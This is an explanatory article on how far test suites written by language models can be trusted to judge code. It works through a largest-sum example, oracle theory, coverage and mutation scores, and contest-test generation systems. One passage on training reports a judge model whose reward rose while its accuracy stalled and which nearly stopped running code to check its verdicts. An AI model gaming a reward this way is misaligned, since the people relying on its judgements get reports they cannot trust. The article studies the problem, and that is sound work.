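# Can language models be trusted to write the tests that judge code?

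## What a test contains and what it means to trust it

Software testing means running a program on chosen data and checking the result. Most judgements about code depend on it, including judgements about code written by language models. Language models now also write many of the tests used in benchmarks that rank other models, in training those models, and in ordinary software projects. The more capable of these systems are coding agents, which can run code, read the results and revise their work. How far a passing result can be trusted depends on what the tests contain, and one small function can show most of the ways tests go wrong.

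### The parts of a test

A test consists of a test input, which the program runs on, and an expected output, which a correct program should give. A test suite is a collection of tests. A program passes the suite when it gives the expected output on every test.

As an example, a function might take a list of integers and return the largest sum of any non-empty run of adjacent numbers. For [2, -1, 3] the answer is 4, the sum of the whole list. For [-5, -2] it is -2, because the run must contain at least one number and every other choice gives a smaller sum. The usual program goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest sum of a run that ends at the current number and the largest sum of any run so far.

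```
def largest_sum(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]        # the faulty version has: best = 0
    running = 0
    for x in numbers:
        running = max(x, running + x)
        best = max(best, running)
    return best
```

The faulty version differs in one line, which starts the running best at 0. It still returns 4 on [2, -1, 3]. It is right on every list that contains a zero or a positive number, because the correct answer is then at least 0 and starting at 0 doesn't change the result. It fails only when all the numbers are negative. On [-5, -2] it returns 0, which is not the sum of any run in the list.

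The two programs also behave differently on the empty list, but this doesn't show that either is wrong, because the empty list is not a legal input. A legal input obeys every constraint in the problem statement, and a list with no numbers has no non-empty run. The correct program crashes on the empty list because it tries to read the first number, while the faulty one returns 0, so treating the crash as evidence would mean rejecting the correct program. A counterexample is therefore a *legal* input on which a particular program fails, and [-5, -2] is a counterexample to the faulty version.

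Testers call the source of a test's expected outputs an oracle. It may be a person who works out the answer by hand, a written specification, or a reference solution, which is a program everyone agrees to treat as correct. Some oracles need no expected output, because a crash on a legal input is a failure whatever the right answer was. Checking for crashes is easy, but it would miss the bug in the faulty function, which never crashes. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observed that researchers had worked on generating inputs automatically for nearly four decades without solving the problem of checking the outputs. A language model can supply both the input and the expected output at once, which makes it easy to overlook that these are separate jobs. It may pick an excellent input, such as [-5, -2], and then write down the wrong answer for it.

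### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is a wrong program that passes the suite, and a false reject is a correct program that fails it. Four possible tests of the largest-sum function show how each happens.

| Test input | Expected output in the suite | Correct program | Faulty program | Which program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, -1, 3] | 4 | 4 | 4 | both |
| [-5, -2] | -2 | -2 | 0 | the correct one |
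| [-5, -2] | 0 (wrong) | -2 | 0 | the faulty one |
| [] (illegal) | 0 | crashes | 0 | the faulty one |

A suite of a hundred tests like the one in the first row accepts the faulty program. Its expected outputs are all right, but it has no all-negative list, and long random lists are hardly ever all negative. The test in the third row is worse because it rejects the correct program and accepts the faulty one. A model could easily write such a test, because in a common variant of the problem the run may be empty. An empty run has a sum of 0, so 0 is the correct answer for [-5, -2] in that variant. If the same model also wrote the program, it may have confused the two variants there too, and the test would then accept the faulty code.

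Barr and colleagues give the formal version. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and *D* the oracle that the tester actually has. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, meaning that all the behaviour it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle can accept wrong programs, and an incomplete one can reject correct programs. But *a* stands for behaviour that the tester has observed, so a suite with a perfect oracle can still accept a wrong program if none of its inputs exposes the fault. Such a suite needs more inputs or different ones, and better expected outputs would not help.

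### How contest judges work

Much of the evidence on generated tests comes from programming contests, which offer precise problem statements and large collections of correct and incorrect programs. A contestant sees the statement and usually a few sample tests, then submits a program. The judge runs it on a hidden set of tests, the official suite, and returns a verdict. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the verdicts include "Accepted", "Wrong Answer", "Time Limit Exceeded" and "Runtime Error". *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge usually gives only a verdict or a score and does not reveal the failing input.

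Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft standard for sharing contest problems, requires at least one secret test, at least one solution that passes every test, and an input validator, which is a program that checks whether an input is legal. Problem setters may also add illegal inputs, which the validator must reject, and wrong solutions, which must fail at least one test. If a problem has several right answers, they can supply a program to check the output, since comparing it with a single stored answer would reject other correct ones. Including the faulty largest-sum program among the wrong solutions would show whether the suite lacked an all-negative list.

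Setters need these safeguards. A post on Codeforces, a large contest site that requires validators, warns that even experienced setters produce illegal tests, citing the 2007 ICPC World Finals. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) guarantee that all test inputs respect the stated format and bounds. They also tell contestants that "Accepted" means the submission was correct, but no finite test suite can guarantee that in general. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) reports hundreds of accepted submissions on the Japanese site AtCoder that fail on legal inputs.

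Codeforces does not publish its full test suites, so researchers who want to use its problems have to produce their own tests. *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of contest problems with generated tests, warns that thin coverage lets wrong solutions pass and that tests violating the input constraints cause both false accepts and false rejects. *AutoCode* (2025), a system in which language models act as problem setters, addresses these problems by generating three kinds of input and discarding any that a validator rejects. The inputs are an exhaustive set of small cases, large random and extreme cases, and special structures that make slow programs run out of time. The exhaustive set would expose the faulty largest-sum function, because the one-number lists from -1 to 1 include [-1], for which the function returns 0.

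Slow programs complicate comparisons between studies. A contest judge rejects a program that takes too long even if its answers are right. Xie and colleagues leave time-limit failures out of their bug counts because they cannot tell whether the problem setter meant to exclude a given slow solution.

### Coverage, mutants and valid tests

The ideal measure of a test suite is the share of a program's faults that it finds. Nobody can measure this directly because the number of undiscovered faults in a program is unknowable, as *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) explains. Developers and researchers therefore use substitutes.

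The most familiar substitute is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. The single input [2, -1, 3] runs every line of the faulty function and both branches of its only decision, whether to repeat the loop. Coverage is 100%, but the fault is still there. Coverage would also be 100% if the comparison with the expected output were deleted and the test checked nothing. Coverage can still identify lines that no test runs, and the tests cannot expose faults in those lines.

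Researchers have long disagreed about how closely coverage tracks fault detection in practice. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 test sets from the suites of five Java projects. They found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and the detection of planted faults, but it fell to between negligible and moderate when they compared only sets of equal size. In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues studied the complete test suites of 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation. Chen and colleagues attribute such contradictions to differences in study design and statistics. They also argue that holding the number of tests fixed is a mistake, since covering more of a program normally takes more tests. Neither side's results justify assuming that a program with 100% coverage has no faults.

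Another substitute is to run the suite on a collection of programs already known to be wrong. A test kills a program that fails it, and the detection rate is the share of the collection that the suite kills. This rate depends heavily on which programs are in the collection. They may be contestants' rejected submissions or mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one fault planted in each. The faulty largest-sum function is an ordinary mutant of the correct one, with a single starting value changed. For mutants, the detection rate is called the mutation score.

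For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built mutants of 165 open-source command-line applications and asked coding agents to write test suites from a specification alone. Each mutant violates one requirement by design. One mutant of a code-search tool ignores the second file when a user names two. An agent that tested the command with a single file ran the right feature but missed the fault. Another mutant of the same tool prints a completion script for the Zsh command shell when the user asks for one for Elvish. One agent requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the tool's commands, which was also true of the Zsh script. The input was good but the check was too weak, and no coverage figure would show this. Egashira and colleagues note that their mutants need not resemble the faults that occur in real software.

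The validity rate is the share of generated tests that the reference solution passes. It measures whether the tests are correct, not whether they are useful. Ten tests that use lists of positive numbers and expect the correct sums have a validity rate of 100% but don't detect the faulty function. Egashira and colleagues let one agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, consult the working application while it wrote its tests. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. They count kills only by valid tests because a test that expects 7 on [2, -1, 3] fails every sensible program, so it would "kill" every mutant without detecting any fault.

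### Three uses of a passing result

How much these errors matter depends on what someone does with the verdict. One use is scoring models on a benchmark. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 37 models 232 contest problems with an average of about 32 tests each, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed all of them. Every model's score fell as the number of tests rose, so the smaller suites had been accepting wrong programs. If false accepts add two points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can be wrong when the faults that the tests miss are more common in one model's code than in another's.

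A gap in the tests that changes a benchmark score by only a point or two can lead a model to make the same mistake repeatedly if those tests are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, those that pass the tests earn a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. If the suite has no all-negative list, a program that starts at 0 earns as much as a correct one. A test that expects 0 on [-5, -2] teaches the model to make that mistake. Deng and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained a model to judge programs, 85% of which were wrong, and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model almost stopped running code to check its answers.

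Checking software before release requires a different kind of trust, because the developer cares about one program rather than an average over many. A suite that rejects 95% of a set of wrong programs may still miss the fault in this one. The developer may also have no reference solution, since genuinely new software, as Egashira and colleagues observe, starts with only a description in ordinary language. A false reject makes the developer spend an afternoon hunting for a bug that does not exist, but a false accept means that users receive a faulty program.

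The question is whether passing tests written by a language model is good enough evidence of correctness for any of these purposes. Xie and colleagues found that test suites from five coding agents each came within 1.7 percentage points of AtCoder's official suites at catching logic errors in submissions AtCoder had rejected. In a study by Egashira and colleagues, tests from the best of six agents caught 55.5% of the mutants.

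## What passing a finite test suite can prove

Passing a test suite proves that a program is correct if the suite contains every legal input, each with the right expected output. Nearly all useful programs have too many legal inputs for that. A smaller suite can still prove the program correct, but only if the tester knows something more about the program. Otherwise, a pass is only evidence of correctness, and simple probability theory gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

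### Testing every input

A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) made a similar estimate for a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 would have taken more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware has made that test feasible, since it would take about seven months at a billion multiplications a second. But a function that accepts a list of ten 32-bit integers has 2^320 possible inputs.

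Dijkstra concluded from this calculation that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He was writing about testers who treat a program as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs, and he wanted programmers to reason from its internal structure instead. His conclusion doesn't hold when the inputs are few enough to try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, gives the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can check all of those dates, about 7.3 million, in seconds, and passing them all is sufficient proof for anyone who doesn't need the function to handle other dates.

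Even this proof requires a sound oracle. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl observe in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that oracles are rarely sound in practice, for example because they check only part of the output.

A tester who cannot check every possible input can still check every small one. There are 155 lists of one to three whole numbers between -2 and 2. Fourteen of them contain only negative numbers, so the faulty largest-sum function fails 14 tests in a suite that covers all 155. Testing every small input exposes many mistakes in logic but misses mistakes that depend on size.

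*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight wrong programs that illustrate both kinds. The problem asks for the smallest and largest numbers inside a window as it slides along an array of up to a million numbers. Four of the programs have logic errors. One reads the answer before adding the newest number, so on the array [3, 1] with a window of two it gives a minimum of 3 instead of 1. The other four set aside too little space for their data. One has room for only about 100,000 numbers, so no short array will expose the error. A suite of small cases therefore also needs some very large ones, as in *AutoCode*.

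### When a smaller suite would be conclusive

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that a program has no errors if it passes a test set chosen by a rule that is both reliable and valid for that program. A rule is a requirement on the test set, such as "include at least one all-negative list". It is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the rule or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that satisfies the rule exposes it.

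Suppose a program passes one test set chosen by a rule that is both reliable and valid. Because the rule is reliable, the program would also pass every other set that the rule allows. A faulty program would fail at least one of those sets, because the rule is valid. This program would pass them all, so it is correct.

A tester would need to know what was wrong with the program before knowing whether a rule had both properties. "Include at least one all-negative list" has both for the faulty largest-sum function, since every test set it allows will fail. But suppose the program instead returns the largest single number in the list. A test set containing only [-5, -2] now passes, and adding [2, 3] makes it fail, so the same rule is no longer reliable. For the original faulty function, a rule that allows only lists of positive numbers is reliable, because every set passes, but for the same reason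 it is not valid.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, recounts how researchers gave up looking for an ideal rule for choosing tests. A rule is reliable for a program if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, and valid if a faulty program fails at least one of those sets. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule is both reliable and valid. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every rule has at least one of these properties for any given program, so having just one means little. If a rule is not valid for a program, the program is faulty but passes every test set the rule allows, so the sets all give the same verdict and the rule is reliable.

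Coverage rules do no better, even if they require tests to run every path through a program. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every path is usually not enough. Martin (1976), in *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness*, proved that it is insufficient even for a weaker notion of correctness, and also highly redundant. In the largest-sum function, the path depends only on the length of the list, so testing one list of positive numbers for each permitted length would run every path, and the faulty version would pass every test.

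A finite set of results can support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs only if the tester assumes something in advance. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) describes Weyuker and Ostrand's proposal, which is to divide the inputs into groups and assume that the program is either always right or always wrong within each group, so that one test per group is enough. For the faulty largest-sum function, the all-negative lists form one such group and all other lists form another. This division doesn't work for the program that returns the largest single number, because that program is right on [3, -4] and wrong on [2, 3]. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on both the program and the problem statement.

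Other researchers narrowed the range of programs. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* considers only control structures that finite-state machines can represent. Martin's *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) assumes that the program under test and a correct program both belong to a known finite set. A finite number of tests can then settle whether the two are equivalent, and the expected number is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. For example, if each test ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 tests would reduce a million programs to one. In practice, nobody has a list that is certain to include the next program a person or language model writes.

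### Random inputs

A tester who cannot work out which inputs matter may draw them at random. If one random input exposes a certain fault with probability *p*, the fault goes undetected in *k* independent tests with probability (1 - *p*)^*k*.

For the largest-sum function, suppose each number in a random list is equally likely to be positive or negative. A list of ten numbers is all negative with probability 1/1024, so 50 random lists of that length miss the fault with probability (1023/1024)^50, or about 95%. A list of three numbers is all negative with probability 1/8, and 50 of those miss the fault only about 0.1% of the time. A tester using random lists of ten would need about 3,070 of them for a 95% chance of finding the fault, while a single deliberate test on [-5, -2] always finds it.

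These figures depend on how the tester draws the numbers. If only one number in ten is negative, a list of three is all negative one time in a thousand, and 50 such lists miss the fault about 95% of the time. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. A generator program whose author forgot about negative numbers will never print an all-negative list, however many lists it prints. If half of all generator programs had that gap, a randomly chosen one would have at least a 50% chance of missing the fault.

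The same formula can put an upper limit on how often a program fails. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 - *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(-*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if a program passes all *n* tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty passes put the limit at 6%, and 3,000 put it at 0.1%.

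A function can have a low failure rate and still be incorrect. The faulty largest-sum function has about a 38% chance of passing tests on 1,000 random lists of ten numbers. If it passes them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%, which is true, since the actual rate is about 0.1%.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Someone who uses the function to study a run of daily losses always gives it an all-negative list, so it always fails. Zhu and colleagues distinguish tests drawn to represent how people will use the software from tests drawn in other ways, for example with every input equally likely. A failure rate measured on uniformly drawn inputs may be quite different from the one users experience.

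### Choosing tests with a table of wrong programs

A tester who has a collection of wrong programs can choose tests by which of those programs fail them. Luo and colleagues put the results in a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, then use linear algebra to work out how many tests the collection needs. The table below shows the results for four wrong versions of the largest-sum function. A 1 means the program fails the test, and a 0 means it passes.

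| Wrong program | [-5, -2] | [2, -1, 3] | [3, -4] | [2, 3, -4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts the running best at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: adds up the whole list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: returns the largest single number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: as C, but never returns less than 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the entry for [2, 3, -4] is the sum of the entries for [2, -1, 3] and [3, -4]. The results of those two tests therefore determine the result of [2, 3, -4] for these four programs, and running it adds no information about them. The other three columns are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so the table's rank, the largest number of independent columns it contains, is 3. Those three tests tell all four programs apart, because the programs give the patterns 100, 101, 010 and 110.

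The same reasoning works for any table. A table of rank *R* has *R* independent columns, and every other column is a weighted sum of them, since otherwise the table would have *R* + 1 independent columns. If two wrong programs give the same results on the *R* tests for those columns, they agree on every other test too, because their other results combine the same numbers with the same weights. A program that passes all *R* tests has a zero for each, so its weighted sums are also zero and it passes every other test in the table. These *R* tests are therefore enough to tell apart any known faults that the full set tells apart, and to kill every program that the full set kills.

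Fewer tests than the rank are often enough. In Luo and colleagues' sliding-window example, the table of eight wrong programs against ten tests has a rank of 8, but five of those tests are enough to tell all eight programs apart, and four are enough to make each program fail at least once. Luo and colleagues call the rank a tight upper bound, but it is well above the number of tests needed in this example.

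The proof applies to *R* carefully chosen tests, and other sets of *R* tests may do much worse. Luo and colleagues had language models write as many tests for each problem as the rank of its table, and then up to five times as many. Detection rates kept rising with more tests. The largest gain came when the number of tests doubled, and the rates began to level off after about three times the rank.

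A more serious limitation is that the table contains only faults somebody has already collected. Suppose a new program considers only runs of up to three numbers. It passes all four tests in the table, because none of their lists is longer than that. On [1, 1, 1, 1] it returns 3 instead of 4. But of the original four programs, only C and D fail on [1, 1, 1, 1], the same two that fail on [2, -1, 3]. The two columns are identical, so adding the new test leaves the rank at 3. A tester relying on the rank would discard the new test as redundant, even though it is the only one of the five that finds the new fault.

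Luo and colleagues built their tables from official suites, which they assume cover every requirement of the problem. A wrong program that the official suite accepts therefore never enters the table. Xie and colleagues found such programs among accepted AtCoder submissions.

### How likely a passing program is to be correct

A developer whose program has just passed wants to know the probability that it is correct. That probability depends on both the detection rate and how likely the program was to be correct before testing.

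Imagine 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and a suite with a detection rate of 90% and no false rejects. All 500 correct programs pass, and so do 50 of the wrong ones, so a program that passes is correct with a probability of 500/550, or 91%. If only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct, those 100 pass along with 90 of the wrong ones, and the probability falls to 53%. In general, if *c* is the share of programs that are correct beforehand and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that a passing program is correct is

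*c* / (*c* + (1 - *c*)(1 - *d*)).

| Share correct beforehand | Detection rate 55.5% | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 20% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The 55.5% figure is the best agent's mutation score in the study by Egashira and colleagues, used here only as an illustration. The bottom row applies to very hard problems. If a model solves such a problem once in a hundred attempts, generating programs until one passes the tests will usually produce a wrong program, even with a detection rate of 90%.

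If a test suite never rejects a correct program, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/(1 - *d*), where *d* is the suite's detection rate. This multiplier is 10 at a detection rate of 90%, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the odds after a pass, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only about 2%.

False rejects matter less to someone looking at a program that has passed. If a suite rejects a share *r* of correct programs, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 - *r*)/(1 - *d*). At a detection rate *d* of 90%, rejecting a fifth of correct programs reduces the multiplier from 10 to 8. If half of the programs are correct beforehand, the probability that a passing one is correct falls only from 91% to 89%. The loss can be larger if the wrong expected output matches what the faulty code returns, as 0 does on [-5, -2],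 because the detection rate can then fall too.

This arithmetic requires the detection rate for the wrong programs that actually turn up, which can be hard to know. Luo and colleagues found that tests generated by one method caught nearly all of a large collection of wrong programs but only a little over half of a more varied selection. If the first rate applied, a pass would be very strong evidence that a program is correct, but at the second rate it would only about double the odds.

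Running a second suite may not help much either. If two suites each miss 10% of wrong programs independently, only 1% pass both, but if both miss the same programs because neither includes a list of only negative numbers, 10% still pass.

Larger programs also need stronger evidence for each of their parts. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability about *p*^*N*. Ten components that are each 91% likely to be correct have about a 39% chance of all being correct. For that chance to reach 90%, each component must be about 99% likely to be correct. If half of the components are correct before testing, reaching that level requires a suite that detects 99% of the wrong ones.

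## Systems that generate contest tests, and what their builders measured

Several research groups have built systems in which a language model writes the whole test suite for a contest problem, mainly for training and ranking other models. Most of these systems follow similar steps, starting from a problem statement and at least one solution that the contest judge has accepted.

### From a problem statement to a test suite

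*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem about trees to show why good tests are hard to write. In a rooted tree, every node except the root has one parent, and following the parents upwards always leads to the root. Each edge between a node and its parent has a length, and the program must print the sum of all nodes' distances to the root. Suppose the problem allows up to 200,000 nodes and whole-number edge lengths from 1 to 1,000.

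One method is to walk from each node up to the root, adding the edge lengths along the way. A faster method is to start at the root and work down, since each node's distance is its parent's distance plus the length of the edge between them. Both give the right sum, but the first can be so slow that a contest judge rejects it.

The model first lists the constraints in the statement and the mistakes contestants are likely to make. For this problem, the mistakes might include using the slow method, storing the sum in a variable that is too small, and leaving too little space for the children of one node.

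Next, the model writes a generator program, which prints test inputs. The model could write small inputs itself, but large ones are too long, such as a graph with a million vertices, an example from *CodeContests+*. Inputs that a model writes directly also produce less accurate tests. *X-Coder* (2026), which describes a system for producing training problems and their tests, compared the two methods. Known-correct solutions had a pass rate of 77.4% on directly written tests and 87.9% on tests from generator programs.

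A generator program for the tree problem could take the number of nodes and the tree's shape as settings. The table shows the effect three shapes would have with 200,000 nodes and random edge lengths.

| Shape | How the generator builds it | Edges the slow program walks | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | each new node joins a random earlier node | about 2.4 million | about 1.2 billion |
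| Star | every other node joins the root | 199,999 | about 100 million |
| Chain | each new node joins the previous one | about 20 billion | about 10 trillion |

The slow program finishes the random tree in a fraction of a second, because the depth of such a tree grows only with the logarithm of its size. On the chain it needs about 20 seconds even at a billion steps a second. The chain also exposes a program that stores the sum in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most about 2.1 billion. The star exposes a program with room for only a few children per node. A suite containing only random trees like the one in the table would accept both the slow program and the one with the 32-bit sum.

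*CodeContests+* has the model write about 20 commands for each generator program, to produce tests of different sizes and special shapes. Repeating a command exactly always produces the same test, but adding a meaningless label to it changes the random numbers, so one command can produce many tests.

HardTests (He et al.), a dataset of 26,600 problems, combines several kinds of test input. The model writes ten small inputs directly and a generator program for random ones. If the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", it writes a separate generator for each category, because random inputs might nearly all have the same answer. Finally, it describes some flawed programs and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. For the tree problem, this last step could produce the chain.

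A validator then checks the inputs. Suppose a generator is meant to print a four-node tree rooted at node 1, but it lists node 3 as the parent of node 2, node 2 as the parent of node 3, and node 1 as the parent of node 4. The number of edges is right and every number is within its limits, but walking up from node 2 leads to node 3 and back again, so the slow program would never finish. The fast one would start at the root, reach only node 4 and print its distance, and that distance would become the expected output of a meaningless test. To reject this input, the validator has to count the nodes it can reach from the root, including the root itself, and find that there are only two instead of four.

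In *CodeContests+*, one agent writes the generator program and another writes the validator. When the validator rejects an input, it reports which constraint the input violates, and the first agent revises the generator. The same validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, an older dataset that produced many of its tests by altering existing ones.

The expected outputs come from running a reference solution on the legal inputs. He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions and use the outputs of two of them if those two agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

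Problems with several right answers also need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is correct. The sum of distances is a single number, so a plain comparison is enough. If the problem asked for *any* node at the greatest distance from the root, a star with equal edges would have 199,999 right answers, and the checker would have to compute the distance of the node the program named. *CodeContests+* reports that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers.

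In *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running tests on a large scale, a model decides which problems need a special checker, then writes one for each. *Solvita* (2026), a system of agents for solving contest problems, prompts the model to write a checker that verifies an output independently instead of comparing it with a reference.

### Mistakes in validators and checkers

The validator and checker are also written by a model and can be wrong. *CodeContests+* runs each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. Those inputs are legal, so a validator that rejects one must contain a mistake. This check can't detect a missing constraint. A tree validator that checked only the range of each number would accept every sample, as well as the four-node input with the loop. The developers had no automatic way to find such omissions, and a small number of illegal tests remained.

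*AutoCode* tests its validators on illegal inputs too. The model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 that break a constraint only slightly, then writes three validators. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly, and it chooses checkers in a similar way. But if the model has misread the statement, the 40 inputs and all three validators may share the mistake. The selection also made little difference. Without it, false rejects rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for validators and 1.4% for checkers.

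In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent attacks its own validator with illegal inputs the validator might accept and unusual legal ones it might reject. The agent patches the validator after each successful attack, then does the same for the checker. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. For example, a problem statement may guarantee that a graph contains a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every node exactly once, and checking that guarantee can itself be hard.

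*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for code that comes with a proof of correctness, is stricter. A human expert checks a formal statement of which inputs are legal, and a verification tool called Verus must prove that the generator program can print only inputs that satisfy this statement. The proof will not reveal a constraint that the expert overlooked.

Interactive problems need another program, called an interactor, because the contestant's program sends queries and receives answers as it runs. In a guessing game, the generator program would print the secret number, and the interactor would read it and answer "higher" or "lower". *AutoCode* has the model write three interactors and several mutants of the reference solution. It keeps the interactor that accepts the reference solution and rejects the most mutants. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive problems, also has a model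 write faulty submissions when building its tests. *CodeContests+* excludes interactive problems.

Some later systems do not prescribe these steps. Xie and colleagues gave five general-purpose coding agents the same instructions, a problem statement and one human solution, and let each agent decide how to build its test suite.

### Comparing suites with contest verdicts

Builders of a test suite usually measure its quality by running it on programs that a contest judge has already accepted or rejected and comparing the verdicts. For each problem, *CodeContests+* reports the true positive rate, which is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and the true negative rate, or detection rate, which is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The evaluation used 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each problem.

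On more than 4,000 of these problems, the older CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Judged only by the share of wrong programs they rejected, these tests would have looked excellent. The developers say correct programs were rejected because of illegal inputs and the lack of checkers.

The new tests had far fewer failures of this kind. At each threshold the developers tried, the version with about 98 tests per problem exceeded the threshold on both rates for nearly twice as many problems as the original did. Even the version with 25 tests did so for over 80% more problems than the original, with about a quarter as many tests.

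Adding tests to a suite can make it reject more programs but never fewer, and some of the additional programs it rejects may be correct. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on the *CodeContests+* suites. Increasing the number of tests from 25 to 97 raised the average detection rate from 86.03% to 89.35% but lowered the share of correct programs accepted from 85.68% to 83.84%.

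HardTests reports recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of passing programs that are correct). Precision depends on how many of the tested programs are correct. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the HardTests tests had a precision of 95.17% on the easiest problems and 55.88% on the hardest.

The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that the tests for hard problems were poor, since a weak model rarely solves those problems. If only 1% of its programs were correct, a precision of 55.88% and the 95% recall that He and colleagues measured would mean that the tests rejected about 99.2% of the wrong programs.

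They also measured what each kind of input contributes. The table gives the results for the same model's programs, averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Inputs in the suite | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by the model | 42.42% | 92.28% |
| Also random inputs, or inputs for each category of answer | 64.67% | 92.01% |
| Also inputs aimed at flawed programs | 79.21% | 91.69% |

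Much of this gain probably comes from catching slow programs. He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the wrong programs they collected from three language models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs. On human submissions, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO, an older dataset whose inputs a model wrote directly (79.08% against 81.47%). But HardTests rejected about 7% of correct human programs, compared with about 19% for TACO.

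### Catching most wrong programs and catching all of them

A suite can have a high detection rate and still miss at least one wrong program on most problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both the detection rate and the share of problems with no misses for SAGA, a system that gives the model human solutions. The model studies ten correct solutions to each problem for special cases they handle. It also compares contestants' correct solutions with their last wrong attempts and writes scripts that produce inputs on which the two differ. If a contestant had fixed the tree program by replacing a 32-bit sum with a 64-bit one, this comparison could lead the model to generate the chain as a test.

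Ma and colleagues evaluated SAGA on 270 recent problems with an average of about 41 wrong submissions each. With 50 tests per problem, its detection rate was 90.62%. They also measured verifier accuracy, the share of problems on which the suite caught every wrong submission in the collection. It was only 32.58%, or 88 of the 270 problems.

The two figures can be so far apart because the chances of catching each wrong program multiply. Suppose a problem has ten wrong programs, each with a different fault, and a suite has a 90% chance of catching each one independently. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

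With 41 independent faults per problem and a 90.62% chance of catching each, SAGA would catch them all on fewer than 2% of problems. It caught every wrong program on a third of them, so its misses were not independent. Many wrong programs probably share a fault, in which case one good test catches them together, and some problems are harder to test than others. SAGA's result is about what one would expect from 11 independent faults per problem. On average, just under four wrong programs got through per problem, or nearly six on each problem where any did.

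Verifier accuracy depends heavily on how many wrong programs the builder has collected. If a test suite has an independent 90% chance of catching each wrong program, it has a 59% chance of catching all of them when there are five, but only a 12% chance when there are 20. Scores from collections of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Using more random tests helps less than one might expect. On the AtCoder problems in a larger collection, 100 random tests per problem caught 82.85% of the wrong programs, while 50 SAGA tests caught 93.81%. Ma and colleagues explain that random tests tend to expose the same faults as one another. If the average correlation between the results of *n* tests is *r*, they are worth only about

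*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*)

independent tests. However large *n* becomes, this number stays below 1/*r*.

For example, if each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, 50 independent tests find it 99.5% of the time. If the correlation between tests is 0.05, those 50 tests are equivalent to about 14.5 independent ones and find the fault about 78% of the time. By this approximation, no number of such tests would find it more than 88% of the time.

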